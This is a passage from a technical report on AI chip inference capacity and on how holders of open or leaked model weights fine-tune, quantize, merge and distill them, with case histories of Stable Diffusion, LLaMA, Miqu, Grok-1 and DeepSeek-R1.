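Newer chips also run the same weights more cheaply, and peak arithmetic speed understates the improvement. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates the total capacity of all AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their capacity to run agents grew 4.6×, while their peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. A Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 4.2× to 5.1× for the first figure.

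The estimate combines chip sales with an index from Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, and estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Chips handle this workload better if they have large, fast memory, quick links to other chips and support for low-precision numbers. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, a much larger difference than in peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, made up 73% of the total inference capacity in mid-2026 but only half of the peak compute.

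Much of the 4.6× increase in capacity comes from the sale of more chips, which does not by itself make a token cheaper. Capacity for this workload rose about 1.8× per unit of peak compute (4.6 divided by 2.6). That figure is closer to a measure of efficiency, but it does not account for the price of the chips.

The index also describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. If older chips with more mature software come closer to their predicted throughput, the true growth in capacity was below 4.6×. A short workload would also show less growth, because it depends less on memory.

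Epoch AI expects growth in capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, but the next step on the index, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, is only about 2.2×. *Is a compute crunch coming?* had earlier estimated long-run growth of 3.4× a year for a fixed model. It also found that the number of tokens processed had been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. Token counts are only a rough guide to demand because they mix large and small models. If demand outgrows capacity, chip rents may rise and cancel part of the saving for anyone who rents.

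## How released weights are turned into smaller or more capable models

The techniques in the last section leave a model's abilities roughly unchanged. Anyone who holds the weights can also change those abilities without asking the developer. They can train the model further on their own data, combine it with other versions of itself, and read every number it computes, including the probability of each possible next token. They can also remove safeguards the developer trained into it. DeepSeek acknowledges this risk in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on an open-weight reasoning model.

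### Low-rank adaptation

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so the chips must hold a gradient and the optimizer's running averages for each one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A layer that used to multiply its input by a weight matrix W now multiplies it by

W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank, r, can be very small. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training changes A and B.

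W contains d × k numbers, while A and B together contain only r × (d + k). In GPT-3, d and k are both 12,288 for the attention matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted two of the four attention matrices in each layer, with a rank of 4:

- one full attention matrix: 12,288 × 12,288 ≈ 151 million weights
- its correction: 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 trainable parameters
- both corrections in a layer: 196,608 trainable parameters, or about 0.01% of the layer's 1.81 billion weights

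Across GPT-3's 96 layers, this comes to 18.9 million trainable parameters. The correction takes up about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. Storing 100 specialised versions of GPT-3 would take 35 terabytes as full copies, but only 354 gigabytes as one copy and 100 corrections.

Hu and colleagues argue that such a small correction is enough because a pretrained model already has most of the abilities a new task requires, so its weights need to change in only a few directions. In their tests on models from RoBERTa to GPT-3, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning, or better, sometimes with a rank of only 1 or 2. They expected harder tasks to need more trainable parameters.

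LoRA mainly saves memory. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) identifies the averages that Adam keeps for every weight as a key reason for inventing LoRA. With LoRA, Adam keeps averages only for the numbers in A and B. For GPT-3, this cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is just the size of the frozen weights.

The saving in arithmetic is smaller. Full fine-tuning takes 6N operations per token, of which about 2N compute gradients for the weights. LoRA skips nearly all of these, leaving about 4N, so in theory it could process tokens 1.5 times as fast. Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second on each chip with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, which makes LoRA 1.3 times as fast.

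After training, the user can add the correction BA to the original weights W and store the result. The adapted model then runs exactly as fast as the original. Or the user can keep the correction as a separate file and swap it for another when the task changes. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* noted in 2025 that people were sharing a growing number of these files on sites like Hugging Face and Civitai. Many users can therefore download an adaptation instead of training one.

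### Fine-tuning over quantized weights

LoRA still keeps the frozen weights in memory, and those of a 65-billion-parameter model take up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) stored the frozen weights at 4 bits and trained 16-bit LoRA corrections on top of them. They report that full 16-bit fine-tuning of LLaMA 65B needs more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory, while QLoRA needs less than 48, few enough to fit on one professional graphics card.

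The 780 gigabytes is 12 bytes per parameter, as expected from two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient and eight for Adam's two 32-bit averages. With QLoRA, the frozen weights take up about 34 gigabytes, and the rest of the card's memory holds the corrections, their optimizer averages and the intermediate results of training.

Training 4-bit weights directly doesn't work well, because each change is much smaller than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values, so rounding would erase most changes. QLoRA keeps the 4-bit weights fixed and trains the small matrices A and B instead. When a layer needs the 4-bit weights, the software converts them back to 16 bits, does the multiplication and passes the gradients through to A and B.

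Dettmers and colleagues also reduced quantization's rounding error and memory overhead. Trained weights cluster around zero in a bell curve, so the 4-bit format they designed spaces its 16 values more closely near zero. Each block of 64 weights has its own 32-bit scale, which would add half a bit per weight. Quantizing the scales as well reduces this overhead to 0.127 bits per weight and saves about 3 gigabytes on the 65-billion-parameter model. If a long text causes a spike in GPU memory use, the software temporarily moves optimizer data to the computer's main memory.

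QLoRA matched 16-bit fine-tuning in the paper's tests, but the comparisons with full fine-tuning used mostly models of up to 3 billion parameters. On LLaMA 7B, the usual LoRA practice of adapting only two attention matrices per layer fell short of full fine-tuning, and matching it required adapting every large matrix in the model. The rank of the adapters made little difference.

Dettmers and colleagues used this method to train a family of chatbots called Guanaco. The largest took 24 hours to train on a single GPU and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark, in which GPT-4 graded answers to a set of chat questions. The second largest took less than 12 hours on a consumer card. They warned that such chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy. But the memory saving does not depend on Guanaco's quality, and it let people with one good graphics card fine-tune the largest LLaMA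 model.

### Merging models

People can also combine fine-tuned models without any further training. If two people have adapted the same base model, one for law and one for French, a third can add both corrections to the original weights:

W + a₁B₁A₁ + a₂B₂A₂

The factors a₁ and a₂ set the strength of each LoRA correction. Developers can combine fully fine-tuned models in the same way, by averaging their weights. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of methods that mix LoRA corrections in the hope that the result will handle new tasks.

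Merging takes almost no compute, since it only involves adding numbers. The two models normally have to start from the same base model, because otherwise a weight in one has no particular relation to the weight in the same position in the other. The changes each model learned in fine-tuning can also interfere with each other, so only testing shows whether the merged model has kept both skills.

### Distillation from text and from probabilities

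Fine-tuning and merging don't change a model's size. To get a smaller model, developers usually distill the large one, the teacher, into a small one, the student. In the simplest version, the teacher answers many questions and the student learns to predict those answers token by token, as it would with human-written text. This requires only the teacher's text. Distillation can also happen by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some web pages in DeepSeek-V3's training data contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly.

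The student model can learn more from each token if it is trained on the teacher model's probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. A sampled answer contains only one of these cities, and is wrong one time in ten. The full probabilities show which answer is best and which mistakes are plausible.

Trained networks often give nearly all the probability to one answer, which hides the rest of this information. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) therefore flattens the probabilities with a temperature T:

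p_k = e^(s_k/T) / Σ_j e^(s_j/T)

Here s_k is the teacher's score for token k, and T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. At T = 2, the example becomes 69%, 21% and 10%. The student trains at the same temperature, usually on a weighted average of two goals, matching the teacher's flattened probabilities and predicting the correct answer. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains the reasoning for image classifiers: if the teacher gives several labels substantial probability, the image probably lies near the boundary between them, which a single label would not show.

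Users of a closed model generally can't distill it this way because the service hides the next-token probabilities, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues note in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Some services have shown probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Someone with the weights can compute the probability of every possible next token for any text.

Training a student model on a teacher model's full output probabilities can require a lot of storage. DeepSeek's models choose among about 129,000 tokens, so the probabilities for a billion tokens of text would take up about 260 terabytes at 16 bits each. Developers therefore store only the largest probabilities or run the teacher alongside the student. The method is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

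### Alpaca and the imitation critique

The best-known early example of distillation from text is Alpaca, which researchers at Stanford University presented in March 2023. They took 175 instructions and answers written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model produce 52,000 more in the same style, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on these examples in three hours on eight A100s, which cost less than $100. In a small blind comparison, the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

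Results like this led many people to believe that anyone could cheaply copy a closed model. Gudibande and colleagues tested the idea two months later. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's and rated some 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal or better.

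However, on tests with checkable answers, such as factual questions, programming problems and the MMLU knowledge test, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Using a larger base model improved the results, but adding more imitation data didn't. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and that crowd workers often missed the errors.

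Imitation worked much better when it targeted a single skill. A model trained on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote to resemble those in one test of factual knowledge scored close to ChatGPT on that test. So a small model can learn a particular skill from another model's text if the text contains many examples of that skill. The critique of imitation applies to trying to copy all of a model's abilities at once from a small amount of general conversation.

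### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller models distilled from it. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and the smaller models were trained on these chains. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples, mostly solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and used rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and discarding the poor ones. It then fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama 3 family on the samples for two or three passes.

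Although DeepSeek had R1's weights, it trained the Qwen and Llama models only on text that R1 had generated. Those models divide text into different tokens from R1's, so training them to match R1's token probabilities would have been awkward. In principle, someone without the weights could have done the same with access to R1's full reasoning. Public weights let outsiders generate as much of that reasoning as they can pay for, without a provider hiding it or limiting its use.

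DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps to check whether the small models needed a teacher model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. AIME is a mathematics exam for high-school students, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains recent programming-contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
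|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32B, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the directly trained one on every test, including AIME, by 26 points. Even the distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat the directly trained 32-billion one on both mathematics tests, though the smaller model started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only reward good reasoning that the model already produces occasionally. In DeepSeek's early experiments, small models' answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate.

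Distillation was also cheap. The samples average about 5,400 tokens, so the dataset has 4.3 billion tokens in total. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on it for two or three passes takes 1.6 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND rule, or roughly $3,000 to $5,000 at the H100 price and utilisation used earlier. DeepSeek says creating its fine-tuning data cost another $10,000. Direct reinforcement learning, by contrast, required the model to generate more than five million answers of its own.

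This comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher. DeepSeek estimates that R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero cost $294,000, not counting the V3 base model both were built on. DeepSeek also tried only one recipe for direct training. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025 after extensive reinforcement learning, scored 48 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 41 for the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. The experiment therefore shows that distillation was cheaper for someone who already had R1, but not that a model of that size can do no better.

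The smaller model mainly saves memory. R1 activates 37 billion parameters per token, so the 32-billion-parameter student needs only about 14% less arithmetic per token. But at 4.5 bits per weight, R1 takes up 377 gigabytes, while the student takes up 18 and fits on a gaming graphics card.

### Ability or benchmark tuning

Part of the critique doesn't apply to R1's distilled models, because their gains are in problems with checkable answers, where a confident style doesn't raise the score. DeepSeek also did what Gudibande and colleagues had said would be necessary, using much stronger base models and almost 30 times as much data as their largest experiment. The base model alone can't explain the difference between the distilled and directly trained 32-billion-parameter models, since both started from Qwen2.5-32B.

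The scores nevertheless fit the critique's distinction between narrow and broad imitation. The 1.5-billion-parameter student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but scored 16 points lower on both GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. It had become good at the kind of mathematics that filled its training data but remained weak in other respects. DeepSeek didn't report results on factual recall for any of its distilled models, although imitation had failed most clearly there in 2023.

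A further experiment suggests that much of the ability was already in the base model. In January 2025, researchers from Stanford and other institutions released s1-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on only 1,000 problems with reasoning from one of Google's models. It scored 59.6 on GPQA Diamond, compared with the 47 that Epoch AI lists for the original model. Replacing the Google model's reasoning with R1's on the same problems raised the score to 63.6. A thousand examples are too few to add much scientific knowledge, so the fine-tuning probably made the model use its existing knowledge more carefully.

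Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks, and some models in its data do well on one benchmark but less well on another. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61 on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, but 52 on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, where Claude scored 77. The models distilled from R1 look more balanced. For example, an 8-billion-parameter one from May 2025 scored 61 on GPQA Diamond and 74 on MMLU-Pro. Both tests are exams, though, so good scores on them are weak evidence of how well a model does ordinary work.

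DeepSeek's own scores don't always match Epoch AI's. DeepSeek reported 59.1 on GPQA Diamond for its distilled 14-billion-parameter model, while Epoch AI lists 48. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the two figures agree to within a tenth of a point.

The test questions may also have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words or tokens with a test question, but admits that this misses paraphrases. It also could not filter the data that Alibaba and Meta had used to train the base models. R1, the teacher model, solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, which appeared after its training, so most of its ability was not memorised. DeepSeek reports no comparable result for the student models.

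On balance, the student models learned real skills in mathematics and programming from R1's text. It is unproven whether they come as close to R1 on tasks unlike their training data, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores suggest that the smallest ones don't.

### Gains without retraining

Some improvements need no new model at all, or only a little extra training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results for five types:

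- tool use, such as giving the model a web browser
- prompting methods, such as asking it to reason step by step
- scaffolding, meaning software that calls the model repeatedly and organises its work
- solution selection, in which the model produces several answers and the software chooses one
- data generation, in which a model produces examples for its own further training

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" compares techniques for improving a model after its initial training. It uses benchmark scores to estimate each technique's compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. For most of the techniques the gain was more than fivefold, and for some it was more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates come from different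 benchmarks and from other people's experiments, so multiplying them together would be a mistake.

DeepSeek's tests are a newer example of solution selection. When the distilled 7-billion-parameter model answered each AIME problem 64 times and the software took the most common answer, the model's score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's score when R1 answered each problem once. GPT-4o gained only four points from the same procedure because it rarely found the right answer. Generating 64 answers takes 64 times the arithmetic, though with batching the running time increases by less.

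Most of these techniques also work on closed models, because prompts, scaffolds, many tools and voting need only the text that a service returns. Fine-tuning that a provider doesn't offer or allow requires the weights. Davidson and colleagues point out that governing these enhancements may be difficult because so many people could make them to a leading model.

The 1% figure no longer holds for the most effective training after pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9% and took 101,000 GPU-hours, almost 4% of the total DeepSeek had used for V3. In 2026, Beam's main reinforcement-learning run took more chip-hours than its pretraining. A developer who fine-tunes on the finished model's answers avoids most of this computation, as DeepSeek did for its student models.

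## What happened after particular leaks and open releases

How quickly people apply these techniques to a newly public model, and how well the result works, varies a lot between releases. Some of the best-known demonstrations ran a model on a device too slow for practical use. An adult reads about 240 words a minute, or roughly six tokens a second, so a chat model that writes much more slowly than that is tedious to use. A useful chat model also has to write coherently and do what the user asks.

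### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of a few dozen sampling steps. Each step runs the main network, so halving the number of steps roughly halves the time.

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion to researchers on 10 August 2022 and to everyone on 22 August. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said the model needed under 10 gigabytes of memory on a home graphics card and could make a 512 by 512 pixel picture in a few seconds. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* later gave the figure as 6.9 gigabytes. The earlier number was only an upper limit, so the model may not have become much smaller between the two releases. At the public release, Stability AI recommended Nvidia cards and promised versions for AMD cards and Apple laptops.

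A programmer with the username basujindal reduced the memory needed further. *Optimized Stable Diffusion* splits the model into four parts and keeps each one on the graphics card only while it is in use. It makes a standard picture with 4 gigabytes of memory, in under 25 seconds on an RTX 2060, a mid-range card from 2019. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to 16 August, six days before the public release, so the work began while only researchers officially had the weights. That date doesn't show when the program first fitted into 4 gigabytes, although splitting the model was the first change in the project's log. The weights and the arithmetic stay essentially the same, so the pictures are as good as before but take longer to make.

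Ten months after the release, engineers at Google had the model running on recent smartphones. Google's *Speed is all you need* (2023) reports that the original, undistilled model made a picture of the same size in less than 12 seconds using 20 steps, or at most 0.6 seconds per step. The example command for the low-memory desktop version uses 50 steps, and if the 25 seconds refer to that setting, the RTX 2060 took up to 0.5 seconds per step. The phone probably finished sooner only because it took fewer steps. Too few steps leave a picture blurred or malformed, though later sampling methods made 20 enough for most purposes. Distilled versions from late 2023 need only about four, but they required training new weights.

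Many users also wanted the model to draw their own face or dog, which takes further training. DreamBooth, a method that Google researchers published in 2022, does this with a handful of photographs. Its memory needs depend on how much of the model the user trains:

- Training the text encoder, the part that reads the description, along with the image network takes at least 24 gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*. Few home cards have that much.
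- Training can fit into 16 gigabytes if the software recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them and keeps the optimizer's averages at 8 bits, as BOINC AI explains in its copy of the documentation.
- On a 12-gigabyte card, geocine, in *Dreambooth Training in WIndows no WSL, 12GB VRAM*, measured a setup that filled 93% of the memory with every other program that used the card closed. The guide credits six other programmers.

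Recomputing takes extra time but doesn't reduce quality. Part of the reduction from 24 to 16 gigabytes comes from leaving the text encoder untrained, which can make the results worse, especially for faces.

### LLaMA in its first ten days

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers and government organisations. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to a Thursday, which must be 2 March because people were already running the model on 4 March, but other accounts give 3 March. According to Fortune (2023), Meta told reporters that it would not abandon its open research. During March, Meta got Hugging Face and GitHub to take down copies and a download script, but the files kept circulating through BitTorrent, which has no central server to shut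 down.

gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a 4 March post in which a user reported loading the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. The weights take up only 13 gigabytes at 16 bits, so the software was probably reserving the rest for processing many texts at once. A later account in Hackaday (2023) says Meta recommended at least 10 gigabytes for the larger models, which cannot be right for 16-bit weights because even the smallest model needs 13.

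Six days after that post, Gerganov published *llama.cpp*. The project's first description (Gerganov, 2023) shows the 7-billion-parameter model running on a MacBook in 4.5 gigabytes of memory, with 4.0 for the weights and 0.5 for the cache. Most of the saving came from storing the weights at about 4 bits each, but some came from limiting texts to 512 tokens. LLaMA could handle 2,048 tokens, for which the same cache would take 2 gigabytes.

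Gerganov had put the program together in an evening and did not know whether it worked correctly. He was able to do it so fast partly because he had been writing the underlying library, GGML, since September 2022 and had already used it for a speech-recognition model. The first version supported only the smallest LLaMA model. The text it generated started well but usually became much worse after 30 to 40 tokens, and Gerganov did not yet know how much the quantization reduced the quality.

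Other people had the model on much smaller machines within days. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, collected their reports, which give these speeds for the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Device | Date | Time per token | Time for a 100-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook | 10 March | 0.055 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Raspberry Pi 4 with 4 GB | 12 March | about 10 seconds | 23 minutes |
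| Pixel 6 phone | 13 March | 26 seconds | 1 hour |

Willison dates the programmer Artem Andreenko's announcement of the Raspberry Pi run to 12 March. Some histories give 11 March, the date of Willison's article, but he added the run to the article later. The Pi is a computer the size of a bank card. Its 4 gigabytes of memory could not hold both the weights and the cache, so it probably had to fetch part of the model from a storage card for every token. It produced a tenth of a token per second, which is too slow for a conversation. The MacBook produced 18 tokens per second, three times as fast as people read.

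### From running LLaMA to using it

Besides being slow, LLaMA was hard to prompt. Meta had trained it only to continue text, not to follow instructions. *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, a set of notes from 10 to 12 March, records what the models wrote. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly gave Neil Armstrong's age at the Moon landing and produced some working Python code. Asked for punning names for a coffee shop run by otters, it listed "The Stag and Doe Café" and a dozen others, none of which was a pun or had anything to do with otters, and the 13-billion-parameter model soon repeated the word "Beaver" over and over. None of the prompts tried in the notes made LLaMA summarise anything.

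Alpaca, the Stanford fine-tune described in the last section, removed much of that difficulty on 13 March. By 18 March, *Week 3 of LLaMA* (zeke, 2023) listed Kevin Kwok's version of llama.cpp for Alpaca, Eric Wang's LoRA recipe for reproducing the fine-tune, a rewrite in the programming language Rust, a one-line installer and a desktop application. Apart from Stanford and Replicate, the hosting company that published the list, the contributors were mostly individual programmers. Someone with a recent laptop could therefore run LLaMA a week after the leak and give it instructions about a week after that.

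The larger models took a few more weeks. On 5 April Justine Tunney (2023) described a change that let llama.cpp read the weights directly from the file instead of copying them into memory first. With this change, the 30-billion-parameter model, which was 20 gigabytes at 4 bits, ran comfortably on a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory. Users also told her they had run the 13-billion-parameter model on an old Android phone, though her post doesn't give its speed.

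By the middle of 2023 the project had measured what compression cost. *Inference of LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, a later version of the project's description, reports perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better, and a value of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The times are for a MacBook with an M1 Pro chip:

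| Model and format | File size | Perplexity | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 16-bit | 13.0 GB | 5.91 | 127 |
| 7 billion, 8-bit | 6.7 GB | 5.91 | 72 |
| 7 billion, 5-bit (Q5_1) | 4.7 GB | 5.95 | 83 |
| 7 billion, 4-bit (Q4_0) | 3.5 GB | 6.16 | 55 |
| 13 billion, 16-bit | 25.0 GB | 5.25 | not given |
| 13 billion, 4-bit (Q4_0) | 6.8 GB | 5.39 | 103 |

Storing the weights at 8 bits instead of 16 halved the file size and did no measurable harm. At 4 bits, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss rose by about 2.3%, which on Kaplan and colleagues' curve corresponds very roughly to training with a third less compute. A user with limited memory was still better off with a larger model at 4 bits, because the 13-billion-parameter model at 4 bits was half the size of the 7-billion-parameter one at 16 bits, ran faster and predicted text better.

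The measurements also show that most of the reduction in file size came early. In the first version of llama.cpp, 4-bit compression shrank the smallest model's file from 13 gigabytes to 3.9, and over the following months the file shrank to 3.5. Later improvements mostly let the software run on more kinds of computers and support more models. The first version, from 10 March, did not support compressed models on the x86 processors found in most PCs. By mid-2023 the program did, and it also supported Windows and Linux, Nvidia and AMD graphics cards and a dozen families of models.

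### Miqu, a leak without the original weights

At the end of January 2024, a user called miqudev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model to Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Its answers resembled those of the French company Mistral's closed models. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by further training Meta's Llama 2.

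LLaMA had leaked at 16 bits per weight. Miqu became public only in llama.cpp's formats, at about 2, 4 and 5 bits, so most of the compression had been done before any outsider saw it. The 4-bit file took up about 41 gigabytes and fitted on two 24-gigabyte gaming cards from the first day. Cards that read their memory at a terabyte per second can generate at most 24 tokens a second from such a file, which is fast enough for comfortable conversation. Mistral had already trained the model to follow instructions, so people could use it at once.

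Within days, other users converted the 5-bit version back to 16 bits because the usual programs for fine-tuning, merging and converting models were built for 16-bit weights. This made the model about three times larger but could not recover the lost precision. In the quantization example earlier, a weight of −0.31 became −0.30, and storing −0.30 with more digits does not turn it back into −0.31. Compressing the 16-bit copy into another format then rounded the weights a second time. People still used the copy to make fine-tunes and merges, which was easy because Miqu shared its starting weights with the many public models based on Llama 2.

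How much quality Miqu lost to quantization is unknown, because measuring the loss requires the original weights. Results for similar models suggest that the loss was small at 4 or 5 bits and considerable at 2 bits. After the leak, outsiders could do little more to make the model cheaper to run, and they worked mainly on changing what it could do.

### Grok-1, a release that few people built on

Elon Musk's xAI published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024 under a licence that allows commercial use. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, and it uses two of its eight experts for each token. At 8 bits the weights take up about 314 gigabytes. Four H100s have 320 gigabytes of memory, which leaves almost no room for the cache, so in practice running the model needed a machine with eight. xAI's example program was also slow, because xAI had chosen simple code for the experts over fast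 code.

Volunteers added support for Grok-1 to llama.cpp within about a week of its release, about as fast as Gerganov had got LLaMA running. Quantizing the model to 4.5 bits per weight reduced it to 177 gigabytes. Few fine-tuned versions or cheaper derivatives followed, even though Grok-1's licence was far more permissive than LLaMA's and its weights were openly released.

The most obvious reason is the model's size. Even compressed, it would fill eight 24-gigabyte gaming cards, so the hobbyists who had worked on LLaMA could not try it at home. xAI had also released a base model that was not fine-tuned for conversation. Someone had to do that fine-tuning before most people could use the model, and even with QLoRA it would have needed more than 177 gigabytes of memory.

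Competition from other open-weight models probably mattered as much. xAI had reported that Grok-1 scored 73% on the MMLU knowledge test. Mistral's Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters, had reached about 71% in December 2023 and came with a version tuned to follow instructions. A month after Grok-1's release, Meta published Llama 3 70B, which scored about 80% with less than a quarter of the parameters. Grok-1 uses about a quarter of its weights for each token, or nearly 80 billion, so it needed no less arithmetic per token than Llama 3 70B. Improving Grok-1 would have taken a lot of work and produced a worse model than people could already download.

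### DeepSeek-R1 at home and in data centres

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use. Like V3, it has 671 billion parameters, mostly stored at 8 bits each. The weights therefore needed about 670 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes on a machine with eight H100s. A machine with eight of the newer H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each, could run it from the first day.

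A week later Unsloth, a small company that makes fine-tuning software, released a 131-gigabyte version that averaged under 1.6 bits per weight. Unsloth had found that reducing every layer to such low precision made the model repeat itself endlessly or produce gibberish. It therefore kept the attention layers and a few other sensitive parts at 4 to 6 bits and rounded most of the experts, which hold nearly all the parameters, much more coarsely.

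The compressed model fitted on two H100s, where Unsloth reported about 14 tokens a second for a single user. Its output was coherent, but there was little evidence that it kept R1's abilities. In Unsloth's main test, the model wrote a simple video game, *Flappy Bird*, and Unsloth scored the program on ten criteria. The larger versions Unsloth released at the same time, at 2 bits and above, did better. One short program is a poor test of a model whose main strength is long chains of reasoning, because coarse rounding harms arithmetic and long calculations most.

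Reasoning models also need more speed to be useful because their responses are long. Responses in DeepSeek's fine-tuning samples averaged 5,400 tokens, which take over six minutes to generate at 14 tokens a second. A workstation that keeps the experts in ordinary memory would take about 11 minutes at eight tokens a second, the earlier estimate for a 4.5-bit version. LLaMA would have been pleasant to use at eight tokens a second, but an R1 user has to submit a question and come back later.

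Data centres instead kept the weights at full size. In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving V3 and R1. It had used an average of 227 machines, each with eight H800s, to read 608 billion tokens and write 168 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, this cost about $87,000, or 52 cents per million tokens written, including prompt processing. More than half of the tokens read were already cached from earlier requests. These figures describe a mature service on a single day, so they don't show how much the cost had fallen since January.

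In late February 2025 DeepSeek published its serving design and several of its fast kernels, which helped outsiders soon reach similar efficiency. In May the team behind SGLang, a free program for serving models, reported 22,300 output tokens per second from each eight-H100 machine in a 96-chip cluster. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 20 cents per million tokens, but this leaves out the machines that processed the prompts, so it isn't comparable with DeepSeek's 52 cents. The team also reported up to five times the output of a simpler way of dividing the model among the same chips.

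These software changes did not alter R1's answers, since they used the same weights at the precision DeepSeek had published. But they lowered the cost only for someone with dozens of chips and enough users to keep the chips busy. Someone with one machine had to compress the model and accept worse answers or long waits.

### The very large models of 2026

At 16 bits, the weights alone of Reflection's Beam need 13 H100s. At 4.5 bits per weight, they would take up 282 gigabytes and fit on four. Generating each token uses 23.4 billion parameters, or 13 gigabytes at that precision, so a computer that reads them from ordinary memory at 90 gigabytes per second could generate at most seven tokens a second. That would be fast enough for conversation but slow for long reasoning. These figures are calculated from Beam's size and don't measure how well it would answer after compression.

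Outsiders have less to gain from compressing DeepSeek's V4, because DeepSeek had already trained it to tolerate 4-bit weights. LLaMA was released at 16 bits, R1 at 8 and OpenAI's gpt-oss at about 4. Going below 4 bits saves less memory and damages the model more than going from 16 to 4. Comparisons of memory use before and after release will therefore tend to show smaller reductions for newer models, even if the people compressing them have become more skilled.

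### The cases compared

In the table, the Beam figures are calculations from the model's size. The others come from developers and users.

| Case | First hardware | Later hardware or cost | Who made the change | Quality and usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
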